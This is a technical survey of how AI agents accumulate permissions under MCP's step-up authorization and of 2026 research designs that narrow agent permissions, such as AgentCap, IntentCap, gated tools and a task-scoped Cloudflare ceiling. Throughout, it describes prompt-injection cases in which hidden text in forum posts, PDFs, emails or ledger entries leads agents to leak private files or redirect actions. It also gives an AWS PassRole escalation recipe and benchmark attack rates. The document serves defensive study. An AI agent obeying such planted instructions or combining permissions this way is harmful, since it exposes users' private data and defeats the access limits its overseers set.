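In MCP, a token grows through step-up authorization. Suppose an agent has a token with `files:read` and tries to save a file:

1. The server refuses the call with HTTP status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the scope that the call needs, `files:write`.
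2. The client adds that scope to the ones it requested before.
3. The client sends the user back to the authorization server, which asks for consent and issues a token with both scopes.
4. The client repeats the call with the new token.

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a client acting for a user should attempt this, while a client acting on its own behalf, which has no user to ask, may give up immediately.

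The method suits least privilege at the start of a session because the agent can begin with a token that grants few permissions. The user also sees each request when the agent needs the permission, which makes it easier to judge than a long list on the first screen.

### WunderGraph's loop between read and write

Earlier versions of the protocol didn't make clear whether the client should add the new scope to its old ones or replace them. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes a test at WunderGraph that exposed the problem. The company's server had a tool called `get_employees`, which required `employees:read`, and another called `update_employee_mood`, which required `employees:write`. The client was an official example from the protocol's TypeScript software kit. It connected with `employees:read` and fetched the employees without trouble, then tried to update one:

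| The client's request | Scope the server demanded | Scope on the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Update an employee, with `employees:read` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` only |
| A request that needs `employees:read` | `employees:read` | `employees:read` only |
| Update an employee again | `employees:write` | `employees:write` only |

The browser kept opening for a new authorization in an endless loop because the client's code overwrote its list of scopes with the scope the server had just required. If write access had included read access, the client would have lost no permissions in the first replacement, but WunderGraph's two scopes were independent.

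Neither program was clearly at fault. WunderGraph's server followed RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for presenting tokens, which defines the scope in a refusal as the one necessary for the requested resource. But MCP's earlier text advised servers to list the client's existing scopes too. If a server did this, a client could replace its list with the server's without losing any scopes. MCP's security advice, however, was to name only the scopes the operation needed.

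Soormally argues that the client should add the old scopes to the new ones, because a refusal that lists old scopes misstates what the operation requires. Soormally's other objection, that servers would have to track each client's state, is weaker, since a server must already read the token's scopes to decide whether they are sufficient. WunderGraph's own workaround is an optional setting that adds the presented token's scopes to the required ones.

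### SEP-2350 and the wording of July 28, 2026

A Specification Enhancement Proposal, SEP-2350, settled the question, and Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it among six authorization changes in the new revision. Under the revision, clients should request the "union of the client's previously requested scope set" and the scopes named in the current refusal. The revision states: "Scope accumulation across operations is a client-side responsibility." Servers no longer have to repeat the scopes a client already has.

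The word "requested" matters because an authorization server may let a user grant only part of a request. If a client requests read, write and delete scopes and the user declines delete, it stays in the client's set of previously requested scopes, so the client would request it again at the next step-up. Elsewhere, the same revision uses the phrase "previously granted scopes", and a client that followed that wording would respect the user's refusal.

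Clients may take time to support step-up consent. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a client that displayed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to approve the missing scope during the session. The user apparently had to log out and consent again.

### One token at the end of the morning

The cost of accumulation shows up when an agent moves from one task to another. Suppose a company's tool server handles both private files and a public forum, and an employee uses the same agent all morning:

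| Time | Task | Scope the task needs | Scopes on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Read a private sales report | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| 9:30 | Replace a wrong figure in it | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| 11:00 | Answer a question on the forum | `comments:create` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `comments:create` |

At 11:00, the agent only needs to post a comment, but a hidden instruction in the question could also lead it to read or overwrite private files. The last consent screen may list all three scopes, but the employee has already approved two of them and has little reason to reconsider them.

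MCP's step-up flow has no step for giving a scope back, and because MCP no longer has sessions, scopes can't expire when a session ends. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects the decision to keep earlier scopes with long-running work, in which agents need more permissions as they learn more and may continue long after the user's last involvement. That is a good reason for accumulation, since an agent that lost its scopes at every step would keep interrupting its user. But the token may then have its broadest permissions when no one is supervising the agent.

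### Scope creep over months

Permissions also accumulate between sessions, usually because people add them. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, calls this scope creep in *MCP02:2025*, an entry in its list of MCP risks. Temporary or narrow permissions expand, for convenience or through careless configuration, until the agent has broad or administrative access. In one example, a developer gives an agent `repo:write` for a temporary test. The agent still has the permission when a malicious contributor submits a change, so it merges the change and an automated system deploys the harmful code.

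Microsoft describes a similar pattern in security advice from July 2026. A team gives an agent a read-only role, then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. The team grants broader access and moves on instead of designing a role for the fixes.

OWASP's other two examples are less gradual. In one, an attacker finds a long-lived token in a log and uses it to give the agent more scopes. In the other, an attacker talks their way into the tool that edits agents' manifests and adds `org:admin`. Both attacks target the power to grant permissions, and a periodic review might find them only after the damage is done. All three examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often scope creep leads to harm.

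OWASP recommends expiry dates for permissions, a separate identity for each agent, and an alert whenever an agent's permissions increase, with a written justification. It also recommends separating the authority to grant permissions from the authority to deploy code. An expiry date would have prevented the problem in the first example if the test permission had lapsed before the malicious change arrived. An alert alone would not have prevented it, because the developer had a good justification at the time.

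### When two permissions imply a third

Besides making a token larger, a union can create permissions that were in neither of its parts. This can't happen if every rule derives a permission from a single other one. Each implied permission then traces back to one permission in A or in B, so

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

The equation fails if some rule needs two permissions at once. Suppose p and q together imply r, and there are no other rules. Let A = {p} and B = {q}. Both sets are closed, because neither contains the pair that the rule needs. Their union contains the pair but not r, so it is not closed:

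```
cl(A) ∪ cl(B)  = {p, q}
cl(A ∪ B)      = {p, q, r}
```

Java's combined "read,write" permission follows such a rule. Intersections don't have this problem, because they stay closed even under rules of this kind.

If p and q together imply r, a person who approves p on Monday and q on Thursday has also granted r, although neither request included it. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare each new permission with all the existing ones. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, not counting rules that need three permissions.

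### Passing a role on AWS

AWS has a well-known rule of this kind. Its Lambda service runs small functions on demand, each under a role that determines what the function may do. Whoever creates a function also chooses its role. According to Sallai's *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM*, AWS then checks that the creator has both `lambda:CreateFunction` and `iam:PassRole` for the chosen role.

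`iam:PassRole` does nothing by itself, because AWS has no separate operation for passing a role. `lambda:CreateFunction` alone doesn't let anyone attach a role to a function. Someone with both can write a function that does whatever the role allows, and needs only a way to run it, such as `lambda:InvokeFunction`:

```
iam:PassRole for role X
  + lambda:CreateFunction
  + lambda:InvokeFunction
  = use of everything role X may do
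```

In an example from AWS, Alice isn't allowed to use the company's S3 file storage. But if she can pass a role with S3 access to a function, the function can reach the files for her. AWS therefore advises administrators not to let users pass roles with more permissions than the users should have. The intersection rule doesn't prevent this indirect access, because each of Alice's requests is within her permissions and the function acts under the role's.

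An agent could collect these permissions on separate jobs, receiving `iam:PassRole` on Monday to start a virtual machine and permission to create and run functions on Thursday. AWS lets an administrator limit which roles someone may pass and to which service. If Monday's permission covers only the virtual machine service, the agent can't use it to pass a role to a function on Thursday. If the administrator instead uses a wildcard to allow any role, which AWS advises against in most cases, the agent can combine the two permissions.

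### Private files and public comments

The agent with the sales report has a different dangerous pair, `files:read` and `comments:create`, which together let it publish a private file on the forum. The AWS combination gives the caller access to new operations, but this pair does not, because reading a file and posting a comment each need only their own permission. A closure would therefore include the power to disclose the file only if somebody had thought to add "disclose a private file" to the rules.

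The employee may both read the report and post on the forum, so her ceiling allows the two permissions together. Her employer trusts her not to post the report's contents on the forum, but can't trust a language model to the same extent.

The two permissions can be on separate tokens. Each MCP token works at a single server, so if the files and the forum had separate servers, the agent would have two tokens and neither server would have information about the other. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft recommends tools that analyze all of an agent's permissions together. Such a tool needs information from every connection, which the client has but an individual server doesn't.

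### Separate tokens, expiry and dropped scopes

A client can avoid the union by using separate tokens. WunderGraph's client could have kept the `employees:read` token, obtained a second one for `employees:write`, and sent whichever the call required. This would have ended the loop, and anyone who stole one token would have gained only one of the two permissions.

But the client must know which token each tool needs, and MCP has no standard way for a server to list the scopes for each tool. Separate tokens also give little protection against prompt injection. The client attaches the right token to whatever call the model chooses, so a misled model can use both. To prevent that, the company could divide the work between two agents and withhold the file token from the one that reads strangers' questions.

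Short-lived access tokens limit accumulation only if the permission behind them also expires. A token may last an hour, but the client can often use a refresh token to get another with the same scopes without asking the user. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) notes that an agent can stay connected for days this way. In its example, an agent deletes a production database with a scope that the user granted three hours earlier, when she connected the server. WorkOS recommends a single-use approval for each destructive call, tied to the user, the exact arguments and a fresh login, and it sells software for such approvals. These approvals don't accumulate, but the user gets a prompt for every destructive call.

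A client can also drop scopes it no longer needs. Microsoft suggests that an agent keep a minimal role, receive more permissions for one workflow, and return automatically to the minimum afterward. In MCP, this conflicts with the step-up rule. If the employee's client drops `files:read` at 10:00, the scope is still in its "previously requested" set, so at 11:00 the client would request it again with `comments:create`. To prevent this, the client would also have to delete the scope from its own record.

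Even then, dropping `files:read` stops the agent from opening more files, but not from posting what it has already read.

### Forbidden combinations

A company can instead forbid certain combinations of permissions. Datadog's *Role with privilege escalation by actions 'lambda:CreateFunction' and 'iam:PassRole' and 'lambda:InvokeFunction'* describes a check that flags AWS configurations in which one role has all three permissions and may pass any role. Few roles have a good reason to hold that combination. The check can run before anyone deploys the configuration.

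For agents, such a rule has to examine closures, because a token that lists only `admin` may imply a forbidden pair. It also has to consider the agent's history. An agent that gives up `files:read` before it obtains `comments:create` never holds both at once, but it can still post the report. A stricter rule would deny `comments:create` for the rest of the session once the agent had opened a private file.

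Some systems enforce rules like this while an agent runs. The stricter rule would stop the leak, but it would also stop an agent whose job is to answer public questions from private documents.

### One request for a whole workflow

In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Jia and Peng (2026) propose requesting the union of a workflow's permissions at the start. Each server would publish the scopes its tools require. The agent would plan its workflow, collect the scopes for every step, remove any that another scope implies, and ask the user once for each authorization server. For a workflow that reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events, the request might contain only `drive.write` and `calendar.write`, if `drive.write` includes read access.

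Jia and Peng, who work at Huawei, expect their proposal to lead to fewer prompts, shorter waits and fewer workflows that stop halfway for lack of a permission, but they report no measurements. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft. Its current version is dated August 14, 2026, and expires on February 15, 2027.

They also name two risks. The first is that the agent keeps permissions for steps it has finished. They recommend that it exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke its access at the end. The second is that users may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it. The consent screen could group the permissions by step and require a separate confirmation for the dangerous ones.

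The draft claims to preserve least privilege. This is true of the workflow as a whole, but not of each step. For three steps that each need one different scope, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Consent requests | Scopes held during steps 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up with accumulation | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| One aggregated request | 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| One aggregated request, with scopes dropped after use | 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
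| A new single-scope token for each step | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

If the agent does drop its scopes, it holds no more of them on average with aggregation than with MCP's step-up flow, and it needs a third as many prompts. A malicious document does the most harm in the first step with aggregation, rather than in the last as with step-up. But dropping scopes is only a recommendation in the draft, and the original broad token may stay valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

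Aggregation also requires the agent to know its steps in advance. That is reasonable for a fixed monthly report, but an agent investigating a software fault can't know which systems it will need until it has read the first logs, so it risks requesting too many scopes or too few, like a developer writing a manifest. If it requests too few, it must fall back on step-up, which the draft requires every agent to support, and the new scopes are then added to the aggregated ones.

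## Permissions inferred from the task

A system that requests a whole workflow's scopes at the start has to know which scopes the workflow needs, and users rarely say. "Correct the date in article 212" mentions no permissions at all. A program can still infer from it that the assistant must read, update and publish one article. Several designs from 2026 limit agents on this basis. (AC4A works out what each call requires, but it leaves the grants to the user.)

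Nobody lists an inferred permission, so it looks like an implied scope under another name. The two have different origins, though. EmDash's rule that `content:write` includes menus is in its documentation and gives the same answer every time. An inference usually comes from a language model, which may answer differently if the user rephrases the request. Whether the result amounts to an implied scope depends on how the system combines it with what someone declared. Let C be the declared ceiling, including everything it implies, and let I be the inferred set:

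```
Inference can only narrow    effective = C ∩ I
Inference can widen          effective = C ∪ I
```

If the agent receives the intersection of C and I, it gets only permissions already in C, so the inference grants nothing. The union also gives it the permissions in I that are not in C, which are implied scopes based on a model's guess rather than a published rule.

| The model's mistake | If inference can only narrow | If inference can widen |
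|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a needed permission that is in C | The task fails, or the agent has to ask | No effect |
| Adds an unneeded permission that is in C | The agent keeps excess privilege it would have had anyway | No effect, because the agent has all of C |
| Adds a permission outside C | No effect | Privilege escalation |

A wrong inference escalates the agent's permissions if it grants one outside a ceiling that someone declared, so the test for a system that infers permissions is whether this can happen. If inferred permissions always stay within the ceiling, a mistake can at worst make the task fail or leave the agent no better restricted than before.

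### A classifier under a role ceiling

The simplest narrowing design comes from Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. The system determines an agent's permissions before the task begins:

1. It looks up the agent's department in a fixed table, which gives the most that the department's agents may have.
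2. A classifier reads the user's request and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. The riskier a permission is, the more confident the classifier has to be.
3. Fixed rules break up forbidden combinations. If `database_read` and `http_request` both remain, for example, the system removes `http_request`, because the pair would let the agent send company records to an outside address.

An engineering agent asked to summarize a page in the company's knowledge base would receive `confluence_read` but none of the twelve other tools its department's ceiling allows.

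This design passes the narrowing test because the steps combine by intersection. Noyan points out that an attacker who manipulates the classifier can obtain at most the role ceiling, minus the forbidden combinations.

Noyan also built the test set, which consists of 600 requests at an imaginary company with six departments. A language model wrote the requests and, in a separate pass, labeled each with the smallest set of permissions it needed. In a later paper, Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run itself, on 500 of the requests. The other 100 served as the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same job after seeing six examples, and a simple method that counts words provided a baseline:

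| Classifier | Tasks that received an unneeded permission | Tasks that lacked a needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Before the experiment, Noyan committed to two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and the classifier's precision (the share of its grants that were correct, averaged over the permissions) had to reach 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions.

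To measure the whole design, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 scored 31. The role ceiling alone reduced the average score to about 22.4, and adding the classifier reduced it to about 4.9. Noyan's headline figure, an 84.4 percent reduction, compares this with agents that hold every permission. The reduction is 78.3 percent when compared with the role ceiling, a more realistic baseline. Only about 0.5 of the remaining 4.9 points came from permissions the task didn't need, which is close to least privilege. But the reduction also includes needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, and 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one.

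The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect after the classifier, which never let such a combination through. Noyan also applied the rules directly to the role ceilings, as if an attacker had bypassed the classifier. They lowered three of the six ceilings by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked between 6 and 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both halves of the forbidden pair. Noyan concludes that the system should instead block one half of a pair only after an agent has used the other, but has not tested this.

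All the requests were legitimate and no agent carried them out, so the evaluation gives no attack success rate. It also doesn't measure the delay the classifier adds. Noyan cites published timings of tens to several hundred milliseconds for similar models.

### Tools that stay hidden until authorized

Risk-aware causal gating infers which tools an agent should see at each step. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, assume that the application refuses any call to a tool it hasn't shown, so that hiding a tool really does withhold the permission. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A risky tool's contract also names an authorization fact, such as `recipient_confirmed` for sending email. At every step, the system does the following:

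1. It searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that leads from the known facts to the goal, with a penalty for risky tools.
2. It selects the tools in that sequence that could run next.
3. It hides any risky tool whose authorization fact is missing.
4. If nothing is left, it shows the least risky tool that can establish the missing fact. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent can search, read and draft, but it sees `send_email` only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the user asked only for a summary, the agent would never see `send_email`.

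The design passes the narrowing test as long as text from outside can't create an authorization fact. If an email's body could set `recipient_confirmed`, an attacker could send an email that adds a tool the contracts were supposed to withhold. The contracts also don't cover the user's own permissions, so the services behind the tools still have to check those.

Iyer and Babu wrote their own test set, RiskGate, with 182 tasks. In 80 of them, a risky tool looks useful before the agent has authorization for it, or when the task doesn't need it at all. Three wordings of a hidden instruction for each of the 80 tasks made 240 attacks. The main experiment used a simulated agent that obeyed any hidden instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool:

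| Tools shown to the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used for tool descriptions, per task |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 29,875 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool that could run now | 75% | 2,464 |
| The next tool toward the goal, ignoring risk | 25% | 1,252 |
| The next tool toward the goal, with gating | 0% | 1,350 |

The simulated agent completed every task under all five methods. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text forge the authorization fact, attacks against the gated agent succeeded 25 percent of the time, as often as with no gate.

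Iyer and Babu repeated the tests in the last two rows with seven real models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. For every model, the gate reduced successful attacks from 25 percent to zero, and every model completed all the tasks that needed authorization. The gate increased the average number of tokens per task from 2,101 to 2,456, or 17 percent. The identical results are weak evidence about the models because Iyer and Babu had built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, which accounts for the 25 percent, and, where the software allowed it, they made models choose a tool at each step. RiskGate also supplies each goal in machine-readable form, so these results don't show how often a system would misunderstand what the user wanted.

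Hiding tools doesn't prevent misuse of a tool the agent legitimately needs. When the gate makes `send_email` available, it doesn't check the address, so a hidden instruction could still change the recipient. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this limit.

### A signed token for each call

AgentCap does check such arguments. In this design, from Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, the agent has no lasting permission to use a tool. For each call, the model proposes the tool, the arguments and an intent, which it chooses from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine outside the model issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

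1. The system has not cut the agent off for suspicious behavior.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. Protected arguments have an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the stated intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already has valid tokens for any tools that this one depends on.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others that the agent holds.

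The token is a signed capability that lets a single agent take one action on one resource in one session. A separate gateway verifies it before passing the call to the tool. In a sample banking policy, a token for `send_money` requires an earlier token for reading the balance, expires after 30 seconds and works once. The recipient is a protected argument, so it must appear in the user's request or in a data field that the policy's author has marked as trusted.

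AgentCap passes the narrowing test. A misled model can falsely claim to be paying a bill, but the claim can only select among uses that the policy already allows. A developer sets the maximum permissions, and the user's request then restricts which arguments are allowed. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the payee's name appears only in an untrusted document, AgentCap refuses and the task fails.

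The trust score can also stop legitimate work. It starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused call multiplies it by 0.7, while each normal outcome closes one percent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. One refused call would reduce the default score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could make a payment again. An attacker who can't redirect a payment could still prevent payments by getting the agent to attempt something forbidden.

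Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks that other researchers had built. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and 949 versions with a prompt injection. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, to which Suresh and Gao added 51 without an attack. The baseline was the same agent without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with | Change in completion with no attack |
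|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% | −5.9 points |

Each result comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to write a certain answer, which no check on tools can stop. The others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't protect. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying it took 80, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. These timings exclude any extra steps the agent takes after a refusal.

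Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. They didn't tailor the policies to particular attacks or change them during the tests, but reading the tasks beforehand gave them an advantage that a company's developer wouldn't have in a real deployment, because the developer can't see future requests.

### Policies that a model writes

Progent, a system from 2025, has the model write a policy for each task. Suresh and Gao ran it on the same AgentDojo tasks and attacks as AgentCap, so the results are comparable. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 79 of the 97 tasks without a defense, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. Under attack, it completed 74.9 percent with AgentCap and 59.6 percent with Progent. AgentCap also let fewer attacks succeed than Progent did with both models.

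According to Suresh and Gao, Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted from the task, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. Narrowing permissions by inference leads to such failures. But the comparison was between a policy written by people who could see the benchmark's tasks and one that a model wrote on the spot, and the people who ran the comparison had designed one of the systems being compared.

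*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, reports that Progent requires approval before it expands a policy. The system can propose a permission it has inferred, but the permission takes effect only after approval, which makes it a declared one. This protects the user as long as she reads what she approves.

### Which source may fill which field

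IntentCap applies the idea of trusted sources to every part of a permission. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one GitHub issue in the repository `org/proj`. Text in the PDFs should affect the spreadsheets and perhaps the body of the issue, but it should never decide which repository the agent uses. IntentCap therefore assigns each field of a permission to one of four sources:

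| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, selected files, destinations and approvals | Two PDFs and `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions, such as a skill | The procedure | Extract, save, report |
| The tool's schema | The way to call the tool, and the scope of its credential | The tool for creating issues |
| The runtime environment | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

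A program first labels each input with its source. Another uses structured parts of the user's message, such as the files she selected, to determine the most she has authorized. A language model then proposes a lease, a short-lived permission for one operation. For the GitHub issue, the lease specifies `org/proj`, records where that name appears in the user's message, and expires after one use. Finally, a checker written in ordinary code confirms that each field comes from its proper source and that the lease allows no more than the user did.

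If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to propose `attacker/repo`, the checker rejects the lease because the model can't point to that name in the user's message. The same check catches accidental errors, such as mistaking a table heading for a repository name.

IntentCap passes the narrowing test because the language model can only propose leases within what the user authorized. But a program extracts that limit from the user's message, and if it misreads a destination, the checker will enforce the wrong limit. Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk by using structured selections instead of free text, and by refusing to take destinations or approvals from material whose source is unclear, such as a document the user pasted into the message.

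The evaluation replayed recorded events from four benchmarks by other researchers, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. IntentCap accepted none of the violations among 3,746 security-sensitive events and covered all 3,813 legitimate reference actions. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one as a baseline, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. Nearly all the correct refusals on these events therefore depend on keeping the sources separate. A replay can't measure whether a live agent would adapt after a refusal and finish its task. Zheng and colleagues leave live attack success, added delay and attacks designed to fool the labeling for future work.

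### One ceiling for a whole task

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, proposes basing the ceiling on a template that a person writes once for each kind of task, rather than inferring it from the user's words. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, argues that inferred intent can help judge risk but can't be a boundary, because an attacker can influence it with the same text that misleads the agent. When a task starts, the system intersects the template with the permissions of whoever started the task and those of the agent service, then applies the rules of the data's owners. The result is a single ceiling for everything done in that task, including parallel work and work by other agents.

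The ceiling can't rise while the task is running. If a tool server requires another scope through MCP's step-up flow, the agent can obtain it only if the ceiling already includes it. This prevents scopes from accumulating from one task to the next. Wider access requires a new, separately authorized task.

A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet can lower the ceiling. Silverlock describes an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. The task's ceiling lasts ten minutes and includes the processor, the ledgers, the finance channel and a way to open support cases with a vendor. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the agent until every enforcement point has removed access to the processor and to support cases. The agent then reads a ledger entry with a hidden instruction to attach the full account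 history to a support case, and the system refuses when the agent tries to do so. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and numbers in a fixed format, without free text.

This is a stricter form of the rule that would deny public comments to an agent that has opened a private file. It also blocks innocent work, because if the agent had found a real discrepancy in the ledgers, it could not have opened a support case about it in the same task. Silverlock uses such refusals as evidence for improving the template. It can also suggest removing permissions that went unused in many successful runs, but a person has to approve each change, and approved changes apply only to later tasks.

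Cloudflare has published no test results for the model, and it sells the kind of network controls the model relies on. Silverlock also says the design doesn't solve the problem of a shared channel whose members have different permissions.

### A classifier that reads hostile text

One objection to inferring permissions is that the model doing it can be misled too. Noyan concedes that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description.

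The classifier could read only the user's request, before the agent opens any document. That works when the user types the request herself, but not in the GitHub workflow that Noma tested, where the task description was an issue that a stranger had posted. It also fails if the user pastes in an email and asks the agent to deal with it.

A narrowing design limits the damage from a wrong inference. However wrong the inferred set is, its intersection with the role ceiling stays under the ceiling, by the same proof that applies to any added limit. In Noyan's figures, if an attacker fooled the classifier completely, the average agent's risk score would rise from 4.9 to 22.4 out of 31, and the forbidden combinations would take off another 3 points in three of the departments. The agent would stay within every declared limit, but it would regain most of the access the classifier was meant to remove.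 A company that relaxed its role ceilings because it trusted the classifier would lose this protection.

IntentCap's defense is stronger for the fields it protects, because the checker doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Even if the hostile PDF changes what the model proposes, the repository has to match the user's message. This works for values the model can copy, such as names and addresses, but not for text it has to compose, so a hostile PDF could still influence what the issue says.

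### A request with no smallest permission set

The other objection is that a vague request may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must prepare a report from a company's records. It could process the approved records locally, or retrieve a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Each permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the first plan needs less access.

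In that example one plan is clearly better, but often neither is. Suppose one plan needs permissions {a, b} and another needs {a, c}, where b opens a sensitive local file and c sends ordinary data to an outside company. Neither set contains the other. A classifier that predicts permissions one at a time could output either plan's set, but it could also output {a}, which is not enough for either plan, or {a, b, c}, which is more than either needs.

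A reviewer independently relabeled 60 of Noyan's requests and disagreed with the language model's labels on 20. The reviewer later attributed ten of the disagreements to human error and eight to the model, and judged only two to be truly ambiguous. But the reviewer was judging disagreements with their own labels. The requests were also written by a model that had a detailed company policy to work from, so real requests may be vaguer.

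Zhou and Zhang's answer is to stop looking for the smallest set. The system should look for a plan that is good enough and fits within the permissions it already has:

find a plan π that achieves the goal, with A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is what the plan requires and G is the current grant. If several plans fit, the system can compare how much access each one needs, what it costs and how much work it makes for the user. If none fits, it can ask for a specific addition, offer a more modest result or ask the user what she meant. Vagueness then leads to a question or a less than ideal plan, and never to a permission outside G.

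Sometimes an agent investigating a fault learns which permissions it needs only as it works. A classifier that sees only the original request will then grant either too few permissions or nearly everything the role ceiling allows. Noyan replies that the classifier can still withhold some permissions, such as posting in the company's chat.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish filling in a detail from changing what the user has permitted. If the user allowed the report to go to "the partner contact", a trusted directory can establish that this is Alice. If a document contains a request to copy in Bob, he would be a new recipient, and someone entitled to approve that must do so. For investigations, they suggest authorizing limited exploration first and having the agent request further permissions once it knows what it needs.

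### Unsolved problems

Zhou and Zhang consider letting an agent explore without granting it too much access an open problem. The agent may have to inspect a resource before it can tell which plan needs the least access, and the inspection itself requires access. They also see no settled way to reduce approval requests while keeping each approval within its original limits.

An approval can also lose its limits when an agent summarizes it. An agent told "You may send this report to Alice" might tell a second agent that "the report is approved for sending." Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to its original source and to the decisions that source may influence. These links are hard to maintain when an agent combines several sources in one sentence.

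The same loss can occur between a policy and the credential used to carry it out. A policy may correctly allow one summary to go to Alice, but if the mail service's only relevant scope allows sending mail to anyone, the service itself would also accept a message to Bob. A narrow inference is useless if the system can express it only as a broad scope, unless something else checks the recipient before the call reaches the service. Noyan's `database_read` has this weakness because it covers both harmless and sensitive records.

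Checks on tool calls also depend on knowing what each tool does. A tool may start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, and an old approval would then cover a disclosure that nobody considered. Zhou and Zhang want tools to have explicit descriptions of their effects, but no method yet keeps such descriptions accurate for services whose code outsiders can't inspect.

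Limits on amounts are hard to enforce when the system can't tell whether a request succeeded. Suppose a user allows one purchase and the agent's request times out, but the purchase may have gone through. If the system releases the allowance, another agent may buy a second item. If it holds the allowance indefinitely, the user may get nothing. Revoking the permission prevents a retry but doesn't show whether the original order went through. Some services can cancel a request, detect duplicates or report an outcome, but others can't, and nobody has worked out which guarantees are possible when an agent uses several services that differ in these abilities.

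Existing benchmarks are poor tests of least privilege, because a normal run can leave excessive permissions unused. An agent with far too much access does well on an attack benchmark if none of the attacks uses the excess. Zhou and Zhang call for tests that specify what the user has authorized without prescribing a plan, change that authorization partway through, and count the permissions an agent held but never used.
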